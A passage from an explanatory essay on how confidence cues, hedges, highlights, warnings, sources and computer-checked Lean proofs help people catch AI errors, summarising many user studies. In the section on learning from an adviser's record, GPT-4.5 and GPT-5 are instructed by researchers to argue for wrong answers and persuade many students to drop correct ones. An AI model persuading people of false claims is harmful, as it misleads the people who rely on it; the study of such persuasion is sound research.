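Adding a description cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left the acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. The worker sounded as confident as before, at about 86 out of 100, so participants must have caught these errors by comparing the description with what the helper had asked for.

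Hedges on actual errors cut the acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points, though this second drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But no product could place hedges this way, because software that could identify the wrong moves could correct them. The result is best read as an upper limit on how much hedges can help in this game.

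The hedges based on the model's own doubt were realistic but didn't reliably help. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, since about 64% of all the moves were wrong. Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of the wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people found the missing hedge reassuring.

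These smaller comparisons are tentative. The fall from 87% to 49% involves only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test. The fall on hedged errors wasn't significant. Participants also judged recordings, so they never got a reply when they chose to ask a question. In a live game, a misplaced hedge might add only a few seconds of conversation.

### Why the model's doubt was a poor guide

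Poelitz and colleagues compared three measures of confidence to choose one to base the hedges on. They used 554 of GPT-4.1's moves, 53% of which were right.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the chosen piece | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probability after correction | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Probabilities the model stated for each piece | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

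Correcting the token probabilities removed most of the overconfidence but didn't make errors easier to find. The differences between the three AUROCs are not significant. The researchers based the hedges on the stated probabilities, but on the moves selected for the human study, the AUROC of these probabilities dropped to 0.5, which is chance level, so the hedges carried almost no information about whether a move was wrong.

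Experiments with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that models' stated uncertainty reflects some causes of error much better than others. When the researchers made the helper's instructions vaguer, errors and stated uncertainty both rose steeply. When they added look-alike pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely moved. The models often became nearly as sure of a single wrong piece as they had been of the right one, and usually didn't divide their belief among the similar pieces. A display based on this uncertainty would warn the helper about a vague instruction but not about a confusing board.

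A worker in doubt could also ask which piece the helper meant. With pictures of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns the original worker had gotten wrong (22%) as on turns the worker had gotten right (11%), so its questions were of some use as a warning. With a text description of the board instead, GPT-5 asked more often, but its questions were no longer concentrated on the difficult turns. All three models hedged less than 1% of the time.

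### General warnings

The simplest way to show doubt is to display the same notice with every answer. In January 2026, ChatGPT's notice read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Such a notice can't separate right answers from wrong ones, like the constant signal in the earlier table of imaginary answers. It could still help if it made readers think harder about what they already know.

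Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found a small effect of this kind in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each of 54 questions. For example, it gave the color of the sun seen from space as "white" in the true answer, "pale violet" in the subtly false one and "neon green" in the blatantly false one. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5, and about half saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

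| Type of answer | Rating without notice | Rating with notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones, as a warning should. But it had the largest effect on the false answers people needed the least help to doubt, and even with the notice they rated the subtle false answers above the middle of the scale. Readers also had more reason to heed the notice than they would in ordinary use, because two thirds of the answers they saw were false, while nearly all the answers that ordinarily appear under such a notice are right.

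In a German experiment from October 2023, a general warning had no clear effect on trust. The 508 participants read a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first received a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Both groups found the chatbot about equally trustworthy and its information about equally credible. More than half of all participants failed a question about whether they had received the warning. But everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch an error.

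Telling people how reliable a system is overall may not help much more. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch adults a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable. Others learned this and also saw its statements colored by certainty, with dark blue for about 75% and light blue for about 25%. Neither approach changed how much people trusted the chatbot.

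Their answers to other questions suggest two reasons. People who had received no figure guessed that the chatbot was 68% or 69% reliable, so the true figure was close to what people already expected. And only about half of those who received the figure alone remembered getting any information about reliability. Trust in the chatbot as a whole is also the wrong measure for color coding, because a reader could keep trusting the system and still double-check everything in light blue.

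### Hedged wording

Readers respond much more to doubt expressed in the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no level of confidence. A developer can therefore greatly raise or lower reliance by changing the opening words.

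*Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early experiment on hedges. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the replies, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

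People who saw only unhedged AI replies got 64% of the questions right. Impersonal hedges raised this to 68%, which wasn't a significant change, and first-person hedges raised it to 73%. People with no AI got 74%.

Random hedges helped even though they carried no information about which replies were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check other sources. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the unhedged ones. Participants without AI searched for nearly every question. The people judging puzzle moves had no other source to check, so a badly placed hedge could only change their guesses.

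Random hedges also helped because so many replies were wrong. In an exploratory breakdown, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. With a loss of 3.0 points and a gain of 8.4, the hedge raises overall accuracy only if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%, of the hedged replies are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. If a system is right 91% of the time, hedging at random would slightly lower its users' accuracy. To break even, its hedged replies would have to be wrong about three times as often as its replies overall.

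### Highlighted sentences and code

Highlighting can direct a reader to the doubtful part of a long answer. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on 12 people, who each answered quiz questions about 80 AI-written answers. The answers were about the internal affairs of invented companies, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Most of the answers contained a planted error, and participants could open the source documents to check.

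| Design | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| One color for contradictions of the source, another for unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Two colors plus written explanations | 86.9% |

People did clearly better with each of the three kinds of highlighting than with no highlighting. The differences among the three were too small to be sure of, and the explanations brought no measurable benefit. People opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two-color highlighting and 9 times when they also had explanations. Some said the explanations saved them effort, so they may have read the explanations instead of the sources.

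The highlights were unusually accurate. GPT-5, which had also written the materials, chose which sentences to highlight. It flagged all 104 false sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so about 85% of the highlighted sentences were false.

Kamei and colleagues then gave the same people 20 more answers and swapped the labels on half of them. Accuracy was 90% with the proper labels and 79% with the swapped ones, about the same as people had achieved with no highlights. The size of the drop is uncertain because the swapped answers concerned different questions and everyone did this part last. Still, the drop suggests that people were following the colors and not just using them as a reminder to be careful.

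Earlier research on programmers shows that the placement of highlights matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct code written by an OpenAI model. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probabilities was no better than highlighting nothing. In one program, those highlights fell on a function's name, which was correct but hard to predict because a programmer could call the function almost anything. The actual mistake was a 1 that should have been −1.

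Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change worked better. Participants finished faster and made more targeted edits. But the researchers had found those tokens by watching other programmers fix the same code. Like the hedges on actual errors in the puzzle, these highlights depended on knowledge that a product wouldn't have for a new program. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training software on records of how programmers edit AI code, which would be a more realistic test.

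Highlights also helped people choose between cars. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants chose between pairs of SUVs by comparing each car's cargo space with its length. People using a search tool built on GPT-3.5 worked faster than those using ordinary search, and chose about as well when the tool's information was right. But the tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and many people accepted the mistake. In a second experiment, color-coding the tool's answers by confidence helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make better choices.

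### Several answers side by side

When a model contradicts itself on being asked again, readers can recognize the warning without a score. But reading the extra answers is tedious. Before building RELIC, their tool for comparing answers, Cheng and colleagues watched five people check facts by generating more text. Nobody generated more than five answers to a question. One said that even if he had ten, he would pick three at random, and another complained of having to go back and forth and memorize everything.

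They also disagreed about how to interpret contradictions. Two would trust a claim if more answers supported it than contradicted it. A third rejected any claim that some answer contradicted, and a fourth rejected claims that appeared in only a few answers, even if nothing contradicted them. Two people could therefore read the same ten answers and reach opposite conclusions.

RELIC compares a model's answers for the reader. It splits the main answer into claims, checks how many of the other answers support each one, and marks the text accordingly. A reader who selects a date or a profession can see the alternatives that appeared in the other answers and the sentences they came from. Ten people tried it on text from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They looked through the evidence, edited the text and rated the tool highly. The evaluation used questionnaires and observation, so it doesn't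 establish that they caught more errors than they would have without the tool.

One of the ten said he wouldn't fully trust even consistent text, because he had seen models make errors confidently. Cheng and colleagues agree that consistency doesn't guarantee truth. RELIC would show unanimous support for an error that the model always repeats.

### Contradictions and sources within one answer

Some answers contain contradictions that people could spot without asking the question again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice them. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictional model called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

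| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

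Every explanation that contradicted itself was for a wrong answer, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but most readers still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The comparison rests on three particular questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways. If the result holds up, software that highlights contradictions would be useful, because readers could confirm the errors it found from the text alone.

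Sources helped even though few people read them. Participants clicked on a link for about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Some treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility. That sign would be unreliable with a system that attaches links to everything. Google's summary included links when it gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley museum.

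### False alarms and habituation

In the displays that worked best, someone or something had accurately identified most of the errors. The researchers knew which puzzle moves were wrong, and GPT-5 detected every planted error in the company documents. When the cue was inaccurate, people followed it anyway and rejected correct moves or missed wrong claims. Random hedges in medical replies were an exception, but those participants could look up the answer, and half of the replies were wrong.

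As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of warnings. Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe catches 72% of false items and flags 10% of true ones. If 10 of 100 items are false, about 44% of its warnings are justified. If only 2 are false, it flags between 1 and 2 false items and about 10 true ones, so only about 13% of its warnings are justified. A reader who checks each warning will then find nothing wrong about seven times out of eight, even though the probe's error rates haven't changed.

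People may well stop checking after enough false alarms. Most of these experiments took participants 15 to 25 minutes, which is too short to see this happen. If people overlook a notice in their first session, they are unlikely to start noticing it after many more. Highlights that are rare and usually right are more likely to stay effective, so developers might do well to flag fewer sentences, even though more errors will go unmarked. The danger is that readers may assume unmarked text is correct.

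### What users like and what products show

Users' opinions are an unreliable guide to which display to build. Kamei and colleagues' participants tended to rank the design with written explanations as the most useful, although it was not measurably better than colors alone. In the experiment with the imaginary model Theta, people rated the explanations for wrong answers highly as justifications, and those explanations increased agreement with the errors. First-person hedges produced the best results of any AI version in the medical experiment, but they also made people less willing to use the system, which one participant complained was "very non-committal".

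People sometimes like the displays that help them. The programmers found the more helpful highlights more useful, and they preferred simple shading to exact probabilities, which they thought would distract them. But a company that chooses displays by user ratings could easily keep an unhelpful explanation and drop a hedge that helps people catch errors.

Chat products mostly use the least specific ways of showing doubt. They carry a general notice about mistakes, and many link to sources, especially when they search the web. They don't normally show a confidence score for each answer or highlight doubtful sentences, although OpenAI has offered developers a tool that colors tokens by probability. The clearest warning a user gets about a particular question is usually that a model such as Gemini 4 declines to answer it.

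### How much a display can restore

The puzzle experiment comes close to directly testing whether reviewers use hedges. Adding informative hedges to the same descriptions reduced the share of errors that reviewers accepted from 57% to 36%, which supports the missing-cue view's assumption that reviewers catch fewer errors without such cues. But those hedges appeared only on wrong moves. Human hedges are much less informative, so losing them in ordinary work should have a smaller effect.

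The results are mixed for the recoverable-doubt view. People can use an accurate display without training, but a display based on a weak signal can leave them worse off than a plain description would. The experiments provide little evidence for or against the shared-failing view, since none of them compared a model's expressions of doubt with an expert's. The checking view has good support. Descriptions, a view of the board and links to sources all helped people by giving them something to compare the answer with. The medical participants who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves, did at least as well as any other group.

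A better test would follow reviewers through several weeks of their usual work, with errors about as rare as they are in practice. One group would see no flags, a second would see flags from a real detector, and a third would see the same number of flags placed at random. If the random flags helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from the reminder to check, not from the estimate of doubt. Researchers would measure the errors caught, the correct answers rejected and the time spent, and compare the first week with the last to see whether reviewers had become less attentive.

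## Checking and feedback from outside the answer

The checking view recommends two kinds of help from outside an answer, checks and feedback. A check compares the answer with something else and can expose a particular mistake. Feedback shows people how earlier answers turned out, which helps them decide how far to trust the source.

### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI adviser that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI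 model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong. The first four discussions gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth showed how much people still relied on it.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, which they had felt very unsure about, an assistant that had been right all of the previous four times persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, in the same order.

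The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some students discussed it with the assistant, which always argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a one-line hint naming that answer. The table shows how many gave up their right answer.

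| Assistant's record | Feedback | After a discussion | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of students to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for an assistant with a better record. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With feedback, students became much more resistant to the bad adviser. They weren't paid for accuracy, so feedback can help without payment. Shaw and Nave's experiment couldn't show this because it combined feedback with payment.

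The students who had received feedback on a reliable assistant did worst. They had good reason to trust it, and two thirds of them made an error by following it. People who use an accurate model are in a similar position, because its occasional mistakes come after many right answers. Feedback can help them learn which model to trust, but they still won't know which of its answers to doubt.

People also don't always act on what they have learned. In the first experiment, students rated the reliability of the assistant that was always wrong at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice on the last question. They may have thought its guess was better than theirs, although the question had only two options, so they could have chosen the one it didn't recommend.

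These assistants were trying to mislead, which ordinary models seldom do. Each student had only five short conversations in one sitting, and someone who uses a model for months could learn more about where it fails. The students were also unpaid, which may have made them careless, though payment made only a modest difference in the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### Human and AI advisers

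In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. The AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. When the first discussion began with a disagreement, the rates were 83% and 50%, so the AI had an advantage before anyone knew its record. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics far more often.

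The human advisers were members of the public, not experts, and the researchers had told them to defend an assigned answer, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor. A good record also clearly helped only the AI. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%.

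Jones and colleagues also compared how often advisers succeeded with true claims and with false ones. In the last column below, acceptance counts as a yes-or-no sign that a claim is true, as in the earlier calculations.

| Adviser on the last question | True claim accepted | False claim accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.58 |
| All human advisers | 65% | 33% | 0.66 |
| Human defending their own earlier answer | 56% | 43% | 0.57 |
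| Human arguing against their own earlier answer | 74% | 26% | 0.74 |

This result gives some support to the shared-failing view. People seemed better at spotting false claims from human advisers than from GPT-5, which fits the missing-cue view, but nearly all of that difference came from advisers who were arguing against what they had originally believed. When advisers defended their own earlier answer, their false claims were about as hard to spot as GPT-5's, and an honest mistake by an expert is more like this case than like a deliberate falsehood. The support is tentative because it rests on 123 conversations with human advisers, and the overall difference between human and AI advisers in this respect wasn't significant.

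Across all four experiments, in the first and last discussions that began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded people of true claims 81% of the time and of false ones 71%. The researchers used a model to estimate that this gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, where the AI was almost as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Confidence wasn't a safe guide either, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

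### Who chooses to verify

A system can also offer to check its own claims. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. They then rated its credibility.

People who received a highly conversational reply trusted it more than people who received a less conversational one. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't detect emotions. That belief is less likely to come to mind when a reply seems to respond to the person.

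The researchers also assigned people to one of four verification options:

- no way to verify the reply
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they could click to see whether evidence supported the reply
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before continuing

According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

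People who chose to click may have already differed from those who didn't. Suppose half the participants are skeptics who would rate the reply 3 out of 7 and the other half would rate it 5. If only the skeptics click, clickers will give lower ratings even if the button does nothing. Participants in the required-button group were randomly assigned to it and all had to click, so comparing that whole group with the group that had no button would isolate the effect of the check.

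The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that people who verify answers differ from those who don't. The researchers tested warm and neutral chatbots and tracked which web pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI on every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, but the researchers measured trust only after the questions, so searching may also have affected trust.

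Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, so evidently nothing in the wrong answers prompted people to check them. Most people checked out of habit or not at all. Habitual checking takes a lot of effort when nearly all the answers are right, and it is dangerous not to check if they are often wrong.

Looking something up doesn't guarantee finding the error. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, and people in the tracking experiment who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict or are only partly relevant. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

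### A proof that nobody could judge by its style

Mathematics provides the strongest case for checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a set of well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2.

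Mathematicians couldn't use their intuition for errors to judge the proof discussed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). According to Maier, it came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take 197 days.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, so elegant or confident writing can't get a false step accepted.

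The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification rests on four findings:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement.
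4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker verified the exported proof in only 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes, both on powerful computers. He also found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This second check matters because an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

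The checkers are programs, so they can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Using several independently written checkers reduces the risk, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, the faster of the two checkers above. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

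### What a computer check leaves to people

A computer check establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the check reduced what people had to read from 17 million lines to one short definition and the library definitions it depends on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the theorem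 to n = 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept a correct proof of much less than the author intended.

Readers can also assume that a check covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper that proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with code for one of its corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think so. Code that does cover the result is still valuable. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

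Even the statement of a theorem can be too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The length of the definitions would make an error hard to see, as it would in a long proof, though there is far less to read.

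### The price of a check

Checking proofs by computer used to take too much work for most mathematics. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. Requiring computer-checked proofs, as Kontorovich does, would therefore no longer limit mathematics to a handful of papers a year.

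Most other work has no equivalent of the kernel. A search of a legal database can't confirm that a case supports the argument. A test can show that a program gives the expected output for certain inputs, but not that the customer wanted that output. No program can confirm that a treatment plan suits a particular patient.

When people do the checking, its value depends on how long it takes and how much harm an error does. The expert from the first section makes 10 errors in 100 answers and hedges 24 of those answers, 6 of which are wrong. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds any error. The table shows the total hours lost to checking and to the errors that remain.

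| Answers checked | Total if each missed error costs 1 hour | Total if each missed error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 24 at random | 9.6 | 78.0 |
| The 24 hedged answers | 6.0 | 42.0 |
| All 100 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Checking the 76 answers without hedges takes 380 minutes and finds 4 errors, or about 95 minutes per error. If a missed error would waste less time than that, it is best to check only the hedged answers, and losing the hedges would make the work take longer. If it would waste more, the reviewer should check everything, so the hedges don't matter.

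The result changes again when checkers miss errors. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages dealt with roughly 30% of the errors. At that rate, checking all 100 answers would take 8.3 hours and leave 7 of the 10 errors. If each remaining error wasted an hour, the total would be 15.3 hours, compared with 10 hours without checking.

### Late feedback and the choice of what to check

Feedback has limits outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. Even then, a failed job application could have many causes besides a chatbot's advice. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer. Following advice can also prevent people from learning whether it was wrong. If a hospital accepts a model's recommendation not to scan a patient, it may never find out what the scan would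 have shown.

People who can't check every answer can choose which ones to check by likely harm or by subject instead of by wording. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Such descriptions depend on checks of many earlier answers, so an institution that records its checks can use the records to decide what to check later. But the descriptions can't separate right answers from wrong ones on the same subject, so a reviewer would still need a cue specific to the answer, such as a confidence score.

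The Riemann proof is the clearest success for the checking view, because readers could trust 17 million lines of machine-written text without judging its style. The missing-cue view still matters for work that is hard to check, where reviewers have to decide what to look at. Its opponents can point to the sincere human advisers in the fourth experiment, whose false claims were about as hard to spot as GPT-5's. The recoverable-doubt view becomes useful in practice when checking takes a lot of work, because even a modest confidence signal can then save time.

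A useful trial would give lawyers or doctors a fixed amount of time to review realistic AI drafts with known errors. Some reviewers would have reference sources, some confidence scores, and some both. Researchers would also vary whether reviewers learned the outcome immediately, a month later or never. If reviewers with sources alone left as few serious errors as those who also had scores, institutions could stop worrying about error cues for that kind of work. If the scores helped only reviewers who had sources, they would be worth showing only alongside sources.
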